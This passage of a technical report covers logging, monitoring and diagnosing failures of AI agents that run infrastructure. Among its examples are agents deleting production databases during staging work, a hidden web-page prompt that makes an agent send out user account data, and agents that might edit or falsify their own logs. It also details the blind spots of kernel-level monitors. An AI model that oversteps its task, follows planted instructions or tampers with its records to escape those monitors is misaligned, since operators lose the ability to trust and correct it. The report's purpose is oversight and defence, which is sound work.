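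| Also the environment | It changed production, although the task was about staging. |
| Also the credential | The command window already held a production login before the run began, so any command meant for staging would have gone to production. The repair is to keep that login out of the agent's reach. |
| Also the previous state | The limit was 400, so the agent's call did lower it, and 400 is the value to restore. |

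With only the basic log, an engineer could still find the limit of 20 in the production database. They would probably suspect the agent, but a colleague or a deployment script might have set the same value. The engineer would also have to guess what value to restore. If they guessed 100, the shop would recover in the afternoon and fail again at the next busy hour. A record of the previous limit can also rule out the agent as the cause. If the limit had already been 20 at 11:40, the agent's call would have changed nothing.

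The environment field is useful only if it comes from the system that received the command. The agent's instructions named staging, so a label copied from them would be wrong whenever a command reached a different environment, which is when the field matters most.

An experiment shows how much can depend on this field. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database. They compared two versions that differed only in whether the project's tests used the production database or a temporary one. Current models wiped the production data in about half of the runs where the tests used the production database, and in none of the 15 runs where they used a temporary one. A log that recorded only "ran the tests" would make the harmful action and the harmless one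 look identical.

This kind of failure is not unusual. Wang, Alam and colleagues studied 72 incidents that caused real harm, and 62 of them involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a database shared with the live site. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) mentions a case much like the invented one, in which an agent deleted a production database during a staging task. A later section discusses such cases.

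Investigators who lack these fields may reach a plausible wrong answer instead of no answer. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes a coding agent diagnosing eight incidents in a live messaging system. Five of them depended on several processes using the database at once, and in each of these the agent announced a cause, released a fix and later withdrew its explanation. The wrong explanations fitted the evidence the agent could see, but it lacked access to the state of the production system, including an explicit statement of which environment it was looking at. These are one person's observations of one system, but a human engineer with the basic log of orders-db would be in much the same position.

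### What existing logs leave out

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compared what each logging method captures. The methods commonly record the inputs, outputs, timing and context of a step, but fewer record reasoning and permissions. They explain that software can copy an input or output as it passes, but someone has to make reasoning visible and link each permission to the action it allowed. They also found that logs often cover each agent's own steps well but handovers between agents poorly.

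The evidence for this comparison is limited, because only 16 of the 90 studies propose ways of logging. The rest deal with organising or analysing existing logs. Wang, Sun and colleagues cite five of the 16 as recording reasoning or permissions. They also excluded most industrial documentation, so commercial products may do better. The gap still matters for infrastructure, because the credential explained how the agent reached the production database.

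It also falls short of what an international group of researchers has asked for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested how the absence of such content affects diagnosis. They generated 312 traces in which a chain of components had to update a particular record. In 216 of them, one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record, and every later step worked correctly on that wrong target until a final check failed, much as in the orders-db example. Five AI models had to decide whether each run had failed and, if so, which step introduced the fault.

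With the full trace, the models picked the right step in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. Zhu and Pu then removed the tools' results and other content, leaving each step's type, status, tool name and arguments. The models still detected failed runs almost perfectly, but they picked the right step at most 0.5% of the time. Removing only the field that contained the component's choice reduced that rate to zero for every model.

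That zero is partly a result of the experiment's design. The faulty traces came in pairs that differed only in where the bad choice occurred, so without that field nobody could have told the two apart. Real traces usually contain other clues. But the experiment shows that a log can be good enough for detecting a failure and still be almost useless for finding its cause.

### Counting across actions and runs

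The change to orders-db would not have raised any of the usual metrics, because it was a single cheap call that succeeded. To catch it, the operator needs a rule that checks each action as it happens, such as an alarm when a run whose task names staging changes anything in production. Metrics are better at revealing trouble that builds up over many steps or runs. Each of the following has an innocent explanation too:

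| Metric | What a high value can mean | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical consecutive calls | The agent is stuck in a loop | It is waiting for a long job and checking its status |
| Retries per call | The agent keeps sending the same bad request | The network failed briefly |
| Tool error rate (failed calls divided by all calls) | A key has expired or a tool has changed | The agent is running a test that it expects to fail |
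| Cost of a run divided by the agent's rolling average | A loop, or a prompt that keeps growing | The task is larger than usual |
| Approval delay | Agents are blocked and reviewers overloaded | The request came in at night |
| Actions per resource per hour | Two agents keep undoing each other's changes | A planned batch job is running |
| Destructive actions as a share of all changes | The agent deletes things instead of repairing them | It is clearing up temporary data |

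Counting repeated calls requires a definition of "the same call". *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a set of tests for coding agents, ignores repeats that serve a purpose: rerunning a check, running a command whose output changes over time, and processing a batch. A count of identical consecutive calls would miss an agent that alternates between two calls.

*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also catches slightly reworded repeats. It measures word overlap by dividing the number of distinct words two calls share by the number that appear in either. A call counts as a near-duplicate if it uses the same tool as an earlier call and the overlap is at least 0.8 for their arguments and 0.9 for their results. A run counts as ending in a loop if its last three or more calls are all near-duplicates.

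Repeated calls seem to be a better warning sign than other unnecessary calls. Ye and colleagues had an AI judge label 183 runs that contained unnecessary calls, in which two small models answered research questions. The answer was wrong in 68.1% of the runs with repeated calls, compared with 42.2% of those with calls that merely added nothing new. The two groups overlap, and harder questions probably lead to more repeats, so this is only an association.

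An agent that loops while working on infrastructure can also repeat its changes, for instance by creating a new server each time. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. Most agent frameworks offer such a limit, but developers sometimes leave it out or put it where it does not cover the part that repeats. Because the search looked only for loops visible in the code, it could not find agents that stay within their limit but make no progress.

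A simple counter may detect loops better than an AI model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, planted ten kinds of fault in five multi-agent applications. Every trace with a planted loop contained at least three calls with the same tool and input. The models diagnosing the traces were given a count of repeats beside each step, but their three best guesses included a loop in only 2 to 12 of 25 cases. A rule that flags three identical calls would have caught all 25, although nobody measured how many healthy runs it would also have flagged.

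Tool errors are common even in successful runs. *StateMirror* (2026), which detects coding agents' calls to files, commands or modules that do not exist, reports such calls in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. An error alone is therefore weak evidence of failure, and the agent's response to it is more informative. In 30.3% of the cases, the agent never retried the call, continued for a median of 18 steps and eventually failed. An operator could count these unrepaired errors separately.

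Anyone recording the share of destructive actions also needs to record the environment and the task. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two agents that issued commands to delete tables from production databases. In both cases the developer had recently created the table as scratch space and intended to rebuild it, so the deletion was authorised and harmless. A count alone would not distinguish these deletions from the loss of customer data. Leaving them out would also be a mistake, because they showed that the agents could delete production tables without anyone's approval.

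### Why metrics suit alerts and traces suit diagnosis

A metric is small enough for a program to check every few seconds. Each combination of label values, such as a particular tool, agent and environment, produces one series of numbers over time. Twenty tools, ten agents and two environments produce at most 400 series. If the operator added the run's identifier as a label, 10,000 runs a month that each used five tools would add 50,000 series a month. CNCF practitioners warn that this can crash the server that stores the metrics, and they keep such identifiers in traces and logs.

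The same compression makes metrics poor evidence for a diagnosis. Suppose tool errors rise from 10 to 40 an hour at 14:00. The metric shows when the rise began and, if it is labeled by tool, which tool was affected. It cannot show whether 40 runs each failed once or one run failed 40 times, or what the agents had read beforehand. The engineer uses the time and the tool's name to find the relevant traces, which may show that all the failed calls used a key that expired at 13:58.

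### Setting a threshold from a baseline

An alarm should go off when a value is unusual for comparable runs, so the operator has to know how much ordinary runs vary. Smékal (2026) measured this for cost in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*. One model attempted five coding tasks with twelve versions of the instructions and three settings for how long it should reason, running each combination 15 times, for 2,700 runs in all. Within one combination, costs typically varied by a factor of 1.34, so about two thirds of runs should cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount if costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

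The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost. A fixed margin, such as one dollar above average, would therefore be too tight for expensive tasks and too loose for cheap ones. A multiple works for both. On the same assumption, healthy runs would set off the alarm this often:

| Alarm at | False alarms per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times the typical cost | about 830 |
| 2 times | about 90 |
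| 3 times | about 1 |

Other measurements fit this spread fairly well. It predicts that the most expensive of ten identical runs should cost about 2.5 times as much as the cheapest, and *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) found a typical ratio of about 2.5 in the amount of text the model read. For four runs it predicts a ratio of 1.8, and Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found about 2. But Bai and colleagues also saw runs of the same task differ by up to 30 times, which a bell curve would practically never produce, so there will be more alarms at three times the typical cost than the table suggests. Some of the extra alarms will be worth investigating. The expensive runs in Bai and colleagues' study repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

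The choice of comparable runs matters more than the exact multiple. Smékal's average run cost $0.117 at the lowest reasoning setting and $0.561 at the highest, almost five times as much. If an operator set the threshold at three times the first figure and a developer then switched to the highest setting, the typical run would set off the alarm. Operators should therefore keep a separate baseline for each agent, kind of task, setting and version, and recalculate it after an update.

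With enough past runs, the operator can set the threshold from the number of false alarms people can handle, without assuming how costs are distributed. If the agents make 2,500 runs a week and someone has time to check five false alarms a week, the threshold is the cost that 0.2% of healthy past runs exceeded. Estimating it takes several thousand healthy runs, since only ten in 5,000 lie above it.

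An error rate means little without a minimum number of events, since a single error in ten calls is already a rate of 10%. Suppose the agents make 200 calls an hour and 5% normally fail, which is ten errors an hour. If calls fail independently, chance alone will produce 15 or more errors in about 56 of the 720 hours in a month, but 20 or more in only about two. In practice, errors cluster because one broken service affects many calls, so the operator should check these figures against past weeks.

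The operator also has to check how often an alarm would be false and how many failures it would miss. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, an alarm on any repeated call would have gone off 150 times, 90 of them falsely, and would have missed 40 of the 100 failures.

Comparing a run with a baseline can reveal some faults, but some faulty runs look the same as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues gave models a fault-free run of the same task to compare with the faulty one. For one model, this raised the share of faults it found by 55 percentage points when a tool had flooded the model with text, and by 35 points when a tool was slow. The comparison did not help when someone had disabled a safety check so that it approved everything, because the check had also given its approval in the normal run.

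### Volume and cost

Recording all this can be expensive and can make the important steps hard to find. The cost of storage depends on scale. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that a short record of 512 bytes per event adds up to half a megabyte for a run with 1,000 events. The record holds mostly identifiers and labels and points to the full content elsewhere. A million such runs a day would produce half a terabyte of records, not counting the full content. A company with 10,000 runs a month would need much less storage, even for full traces. Those that Zhang and colleagues collected had a median length of about 108,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, roughly four characters), so 10,000 traces of that length would take up about four gigabytes.

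Reading the traces costs more than storing them. The longest had about 638,000 tokens, more than several of the models could take in at once, so Zhang and colleagues also made a short version of each trace. It has one line per step, giving the step's name, status, duration, output size, number of repeats and the first few words of the result. The strongest model correctly named the planted fault in 24.8% of cases with the short version and 21.6% with the full trace. Diagnosing all 275 traces cost $1.91 with the short version and $16.45 with the full one. At those rates, diagnosing 10,000 runs would cost about $70 instead of $600.

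The objection is right about what people and models should read first, so traces should be summarised, but the full versions should also be kept. Accuracy was poor with both versions, and Zhu and Pu's experiment shows that the cause of some faults is found only in the content. An engineer should be able to start with one line per step and open the full record of any step that looks suspicious.

Large operators will still have to discard some data, and routine runs are the obvious candidates. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes software that keeps a representative subset of traces and drops the rest, which saves storage but loses some detail. AAIF would store raw content only for sampled runs, failures and debugging. But a failure can look like a routine run at first, as the certificate run did for six days, and its content may be gone before anyone notices.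 It is safer to keep the content of every run for a few weeks before discarding some of it.

AAIF also advises reviewing runs that had external side effects, high cost or repeated retries, rather than a random selection. Reviewers still need a small random sample of ordinary runs as a baseline.

Operators should keep every run that includes a destructive action and sample only the rest, because destructive actions are rare and a single one can matter more than thousands of routine steps. If 2% of 10,000 monthly runs include one, keeping all 200 of those runs and a random 5% of the other 9,800 leaves 690 full traces. Runs with destructive actions should be kept whole, since a deletion at step 40 may result from something the agent read at step 3. The software should therefore decide what to discard only after a run has ended.

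This policy works better if "destructive" covers any action that overwrites or removes something in production, grants a permission, or sends something out of the company's systems. A list of commands such as "delete" and "drop" would not have included the change to orders-db, which only set a number. When the software cannot determine which environment a command will reach, it should treat that environment as production.

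## How the records are captured, protected and kept

No single program can capture every field in the fuller record of the change to orders-db. Code in the scaffold can record the task and the text the model wrote, but only the database service can confirm which environment the command reached. Operators therefore need two ways of capturing records. *Instrumentation* is code inside the agent's software that emits a record of each step. *Boundary capture* records what the agent does from outside that software, at the network, the operating system, a gateway or the service the agent calls.

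### Recording from inside the agent's software

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that adds instrumentation without changes to the agent's own code. When the agent starts, the package replaces each of its public methods (named pieces of code that other code can call) with a wrapper of the same name. On every call, the wrapper does the following:

1. It creates an identifier for the step and attaches the identifier of the run.
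2. It writes a "start" event with the time, the method's name and a summary of the arguments.
3. It runs the original method.
4. If the result contains a marked section of reasoning, it logs that section separately and passes on the rest.
5. It writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result. If the method failed, it writes an "error" event and passes the error on.

The package also patches common programming libraries for web requests, databases and caches to record those calls. Writing the start event first helps when a program crashes, because a start without a matching end shows which step was running. A summary of an argument may leave out details that an engineer needs. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low but report no measurements, and they did not test whether the records help anyone find a fault.

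If every developer chose their own field names, nobody could search the traces of two different agents with one query. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and its companion document on agents therefore define common names for three main kinds of span:

| Span | Covers | Standard fields | Fields the operator must turn on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One use of an agent | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier | System prompt, messages |
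| `chat` | One call to a model | Model requested, model that answered, tokens used | System prompt, messages |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool's name, call identifier, type of error | Arguments, result |

Each span also stores the identifier of its parent.

The last column matters most for diagnosis. With the standard fields alone, the trace of the certificate run would show that a tool for reading files succeeded at 09:00:03. It would not show which file the agent read, because the file name is an argument, or that the file listed only one server, because that is in the result. In Zhu and Pu's experiment, AI models almost never found the faulty step when the traces included the tools' arguments but not their results. An operator who installs the standard instrumentation and changes nothing will have neither the arguments nor the results.

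OpenTelemetry leaves prompts and outputs out of its records by default because they are large and often sensitive, regulations may restrict their storage, and the people who monitor a service should not necessarily see its users' data. For production, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span. Developers can attach a function that receives the content first and can remove secrets from it. That function should run even for spans that sampling will discard, so the operator has to apply the same sampling rule to the content. Otherwise, the store will fill up with text that belongs to no trace.

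The names are not final. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. Wang works for a monitoring software vendor, but OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* confirms the move. Existing instrumentation is supposed to keep its current version of the names until someone switches it. Two agents in one company may therefore use different names for the same thing, and an alarm that searches for one name will miss the other. Recording the version of the conventions with each trace avoids this.

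Some fields can also be wrong. Many companies offer models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's, so instrumentation may record "openai" as the provider when another company's model answered. OpenTelemetry suggests also checking the model names and the server's address.

### Recording from outside

If the certificate agent had run a script called deploy.sh, its instrumentation would have recorded only that one tool call and whether it succeeded. If the script had then started ten other programs, opened a password file and contacted a server abroad, none of this would have appeared in the trace.

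*AgentSight* can capture such effects. It uses eBPF, a feature of Linux that lets an administrator run small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It works in four stages:

1. It reads the text that passes between the agent and the model. Encryption hides this text on the network, so the tool attaches itself to the functions that the agent's software calls to encrypt and decrypt, where the text is still readable.
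2. It records system events, such as a program starting, a file opening or a network connection. It keeps only events from the agent's process and the processes descended from it, since a busy server produces far too many others.
3. It links the text to the events using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model's response, and whether a file name, web address or command in the response reappears in the event.
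4. It gives the combined record to a second AI model, which looks for suspicious behaviour and explains what it finds.

The developers timed three tasks with the coding agent Claude Code, running each three times with the tool and three times without it:

| Task | Without | With | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
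| Compile the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average overhead is 2.9%, but agents vary too much from run to run for three runs to measure such a small difference. If durations vary as much as costs did in Smékal's runs, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of roughly 24%. The overhead is probably small, because the tool discards most events inside the kernel, but these figures are too imprecise to establish whether it is nearer 1% or 10%.

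In the most convincing of three test cases, the developers told an agent to download and build a program. Its instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent read the system's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server. The command looked like part of the build. *AgentSight* captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the task. An engineer would have needed the model's traffic to see the task, and the operating system's records to see the file and the connection.

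In one of the other two cases, an agent kept repeating a failing web search, which a simple counter of repeated calls could also have caught. In the other, a team of six coding agents delayed each other by locking the same files. Each of the three cases was a single example of a problem the developers already knew about. They did not report how often the second model flags healthy runs, which an operator would need to know before relying on it.

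This method also misses some activity. If an agent asks a database server to delete a table, the server's own process deletes it, and that process does not descend from the agent. The monitor would record the request but not its effect. If the database is on another machine, only that machine or the service that runs it can record the effect. Likewise, a program with its own encryption code would not call the functions that the tool watches.

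*Cloud audit logs* can record each request to create, change or delete a cloud resource, with the account that made it, the time and usually the result. The cloud provider writes these records on its own systems, so they do not depend on the agent's software. But they contain nothing about the task or the model's reasoning. Providers often record finer detail, such as each file read or database query, only if the customer turns it on.

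Recording at a *gateway*, a server through which a company routes its agents' calls to models and tools, lies between the two methods. Boyu Wang notes that a gateway can record the models, delays and costs of all traffic that passes through it, but not local tool calls, planning inside the agent's software or any call that bypasses it.

Wang, Sun and colleagues' survey classifies logging methods by where they record (the whole run, single calls, or messages between agents and other components), what they record and how. Instrumentation from inside the system dominates, and only a few methods add outside records to a detailed internal trace. The survey's plausible explanation is that instrumentation is close to the operations that produce the context, while anyone recording from outside has to work out afterwards which agent and step each event belongs to.

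### Joining the two views

The simplest way to match them is a shared identifier. In the orders-db example, the scaffold would add the identifiers of the run and the step to its request, and the database service would copy them into its own log:

```
Trace, written by the scaffold
11:40:02.1  run 7c1e  step 04  set_config orders-db max_connections=20

Audit log, written by the database service
11:40:02.3  run 7c1e  parent 04  prod-admin  production  400 -> 20
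```

An engineer who starts from the broken checkout can search the audit log for the last change to the connection limit, read the identifier 7c1e and open the run that made the change. The web standard Trace Context defines how programs pass these identifiers in request headers. The Model Context Protocol is a common way of connecting agents to tools. According to Boyu Wang, OpenTelemetry's conventions for the protocol include Trace Context, although not every implementation supports it yet. The scaffold should add the identifiers itself, because a model might leave them out or copy the wrong ones.

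If a service doesn't store identifiers from outside, it may return its own request number, which the scaffold can save in the trace. Without either identifier, the engineer has to match records by account, time and arguments. Suppose several agents share the prod-admin account, the others together send 600 requests an hour, and the two clocks agree only to within two seconds either way. Any request in a four-second window could then be the right one. If requests arrive at random, the window will include at least one from another agent about 49% of the time. Comparing arguments often identifies the right request, but not when several agents are doing the same job.

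Identifiers are most easily lost when one agent gives work to another. Suppose a planning agent asks a second agent to remove an unused database, and the second agent starts a new trace. The deletion then appears in a run with no parent. An investigator can read the instruction the second agent received, but can't tell why the first agent wrote it or which user's request led to it. Wang, Sun and colleagues point out that good records of both agents do not solve this unless something also preserves the relationship between them. Identifiers are also lost when an agent schedules a job to run overnight, so they have to be stored with the job.

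A lost link distorts the metrics as well. If a task costs four times the usual amount but its cost is split equally between two unconnected traces, each shows only twice the usual amount, so an alarm set at three times would not go off.

Wang, Sun and colleagues suggest that a system could save storage by recording more detail only after it detects suspicious behaviour. This would help with some failures, but errors tend to occur early in a run and surface late, so the step that caused the failure would often come before the detailed recording began.

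### How far to trust a record

First, the record can be missing a step. AlSayyad and colleagues designed their package so that a failure to write a log never stops the agent. If it cannot send records to the central store, it writes them to a local file. This is sensible when the agent is reading documents. For a destructive action in production, an operator might prefer the scaffold to write the start event and run the command only after the store confirms it. An outage of the log store would then also stop those actions.

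A gap in the sequence numbers, such as step 4 following step 2, can show that a record is missing. But an action that never received a number, such as one by a program that the agent's script started, leaves no gap. To find those actions, the operator has to compare the trace with an outside record, such as the cloud audit log. The operator should investigate any request in that log that came from the agent's account but matches no step in a trace.

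Clocks that disagree can put events in the wrong order. Suppose the scaffold and the database service recorded the same request as follows:

| Event | Clock | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold sends request (*t*₁) | Scaffold | 11:40:02.0 |
| Service receives it (*t*₂) | Service | 11:40:04.1 |
| Service sends reply (*t*₃) | Service | 11:40:04.3 |
| Scaffold receives reply (*t*₄) | Scaffold | 11:40:02.4 |

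The reply seems to have arrived before the service sent it, so the clocks must differ. If the request and the reply took equally long to travel, the service's clock is ahead by ((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) / 2.

In this example, the estimated difference between the two clocks is (2.1 + 1.9) / 2, or 2.0 seconds. The two network journeys took 0.2 seconds in total, so the estimate is off by at most 0.1 seconds. An engineer can make the same calculation for any request that both sides recorded, then correct the times before deciding which of two events came first.

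Ezell and colleagues warn that the chain of thought may not match what drove the action, so engineers should treat it with more caution than the other records. If the model wrote "I am connected to staging" but the audit log shows a change in production, the engineer should rely on the log for the connection and treat the model's text as a clue to how the mistake arose. To test a stated reason, the engineer can remove it from the agent's input and see whether the agent still acts the same way over several runs.

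Sometimes a model's response has no marked-off reasoning to record. Some research tools use a second model to reconstruct an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the result is a guess. Wang, Sun and colleagues recommend that stored records distinguish what a program recorded directly from what someone summarised or inferred, and link each inference to its source. Otherwise an investigator may mistake a guess for evidence.

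### Protecting records from changes

An agent that can edit its own log can make the log useless, even unintentionally. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space might delete old log files because they are large. An agent could also change records to hide a mistake, to pass a check or to follow an attacker's instructions. A later section describes a real case of record falsification from July 2026. Three protections work together.

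*Append-only storage* lets programs add new records but not change or delete old ones. The storage system itself has to enforce this. Many logging packages only add lines to an ordinary file, but another program running under the same account can still rewrite that file.

*Hash chaining* makes changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and with a good one nobody can feasibly find a second text that has the same fingerprint. Each record's fingerprint covers its own text and the fingerprint of the record before it:

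*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, record *i*)

Here is a chain of three records, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters (real ones are much longer):

| Record | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:15 login as prod-admin | 0000 | 5b1e |
| 2 | 11:40:02 set max_connections=20 | 5b1e | c907 |
| 3 | 11:40:09 read max_connections: 20 | c907 | 2fd4 |

Suppose someone changes the 20 in record 2 to 200. The fingerprint of the new text might be 81a3, which doesn't match the c907 stored in record 3, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the change. But a person or program with access to the whole file could also recalculate record 3 and produce a consistent false chain that ends in, say, 7e60. Deleting record 3 would also leave a valid chain of two. To catch either change, the operator needs to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, 2fd4, somewhere else.

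*Separate custody* means that the agent's machine sends its records to a system for which the agent has no credentials, ideally one run by different people. The machine can add records there but can't alter them. If it sends only fingerprints of its records, once a minute, someone could still rewrite up to the last minute of records without leaving a trace. Sending each record as it is created removes most of that opportunity. Separate custody matters for boundary capture too, because an agent with administrator rights could switch off a monitor that runs on the same machine.

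None of these methods shows that a record was true when it arrived. For example, if a record arrives with the wrong environment label, a chain preserves that label without detecting the error.

### Privacy, secrets and retention

Diagnosing an incident requires the full content of prompts, messages and tool results, but keeping that content in a log is dangerous. Prompts may contain customers' names, medical details or company plans, and a tool's result may include a password or access key that anyone able to read the log can use. The messages between agents need as much protection as the final answers. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe *AgentLeak*, a test that compares the two, and note that private data can leak through internal messages even when the final output contains none.

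Software can remove known secrets before storing anything, but blanking them out loses information. In the orders-db example, the engineer needs to know that the command used the production login, but not its password. The software can instead replace each secret with a fingerprint calculated with a private key. The same password always produces the same fingerprint, so the engineer can see when two runs used the same credential. This only works for secrets the software recognises, so access to the stored content still has to be limited.

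Storing content separately also resolves a conflict between privacy and integrity. A customer may have the right to have personal data erased, but deleting it from the middle of a hash chain would make the chain look tampered with. If the chain holds only a fingerprint of the content, the operator can delete the content itself and the chain will remain valid and still show that something once existed there. For short or predictable content, the fingerprint should also cover a random number that the operator deletes with the content. Otherwise someone could guess the text and check the guess against the fingerprint.

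Some operators sign *zero-retention* contracts, under which the model provider does not keep prompts and outputs after answering. The operator's trace may then be the only copy, and the provider cannot help reconstruct an incident. But an operator that sends full traces to an outside monitoring company is storing the same text with another company, which may defeat the purpose of the contract. To avoid this, the operator can keep the content on its own systems and send out only timings, identifiers and error types.

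Without such a contract, providers often keep prompts and outputs for a limited time, for example to investigate misuse. The period depends on the provider, the product and the contract, and may be shorter than an investigation needs. A provider's copy also covers only the calls to its model, so it does not include what a command did to the operator's database.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most specific legal duties on logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop a system or put it on the market under their name, from *deployers*, who use it in their work:

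| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise | The same |
| 26 | The deployer monitors the system and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise | The same |
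| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents | 2 August 2026, with uncertain effect before the other dates |

The first three duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The December 2027 date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk. The National Law Review notes that these include employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

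Article 73 is in a different part of the Act and is not named in the postponement. But the rules that define a high-risk system are postponed, so it is unclear how much Article 73 can require before December 2027. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template to help providers prepare.

Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Two days is still little time to find the right trace if nobody has linked the audit log to the agent's runs.

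The article also requires providers who are investigating to tell the authorities before they alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. An engineer who wants to test a new prompt on the live system should therefore first save the old prompt, settings and logs, and make sure the authorities know about the planned change.

The European Parliament and Council also let the EU's AI Office order operators of some AI systems to retain all data the Office considers necessary to check compliance. These are mainly systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. Operators who ignore an order risk a fine. A sensible retention period is still necessary, because an order cannot recover data that has already been deleted.

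Most agents that maintain servers will probably fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, even in critical infrastructure. In that sector, the rules cover AI used as a safety component, which the 2026 amendment limits to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The amendment excludes systems that serve only automation, efficiency or convenience. The rules would therefore probably not cover an agent that renews certificates for a power company, although its mistakes could cause an outage.

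Rao and colleagues wrote their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose guidance is generally voluntary. An American operator's duties to keep records therefore come mainly from contracts, state law and the rules of its industry.

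## Experiments on finding the cause of a failed run

A complete and trustworthy record helps with diagnosis only if someone can find the cause in it. To test whether AI models can, researchers collect failed runs, ask people to label the causes, and count how often a model names the same ones. In long runs where nobody planted the fault, models usually name the right step less than half the time, though they do better at naming the right agent.

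### How people labelled the failures

MAST is a list of 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems, grouped into flaws in system design, misalignment between agents and poor checking of results. It draws on more than 1,600 traces, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an overview of the field. An AI model can apply the labels to new traces. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which used MAST to analyse its own failed runs, reports that this model's labels were 94% accurate in the original validation. The model's agreement with experts was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

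An operator can use MAST to learn which kinds of failure are common, but not to find where a particular run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem and introduces Who&When, the collection of 184 labelled failures described earlier. The runs come from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer questions requiring research on the web or in files. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, or about 27 minutes per run. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three settled these by discussion.

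For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators looked for every error in 148 traces of research and coding tasks, whether or not it caused a failure. They found 841, nearly six per trace. Reviewers then checked 63 of the traces and changed the labels of 5% to 6% of the steps. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement, but a reviewer who sees an existing label may accept one they would not have chosen themselves. Many of the errors were minor. Formatting mistakes and failures to follow an instruction made up 42% of the total.

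In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well experts agreed before they had discussed anything. Their TraceElephant collection contains 220 failed runs from three systems, including one that fixes software bugs. The experts' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale much like kappa, was 0.72 for the responsible agent or component and 0.64 for the step. Even people with the full trace often choose different steps, so a model that disagrees with the final label is not always wrong.

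*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports better agreement, with an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs that three people labelled separately. Its collection has 170 failed runs. The annotators marked every failure in a run, then picked the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. They had a checklist of yes-or-no questions for choosing between nine categories of cause. Clear instructions probably help, but the runs in the two collections differ too much to be sure that the instructions explain the better agreement.

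### How often models find the same step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues reported the first scores, using GPT-4o in three ways. The model read the whole trace at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the trace contained the error. Reading the whole trace worked best for naming the agent responsible, with 53.5% accuracy compared with about 21% for random guessing. Reading step by step worked best for naming the step, but its 14.2% accuracy was close to the roughly 12% expected from guessing. In runs of more than 90 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

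TRAIL's first results were also poor. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on research tasks and 5% on coding tasks when it had to identify both the location and the type of an error. The length of the traces was part of the problem. The coding traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models could not process them.

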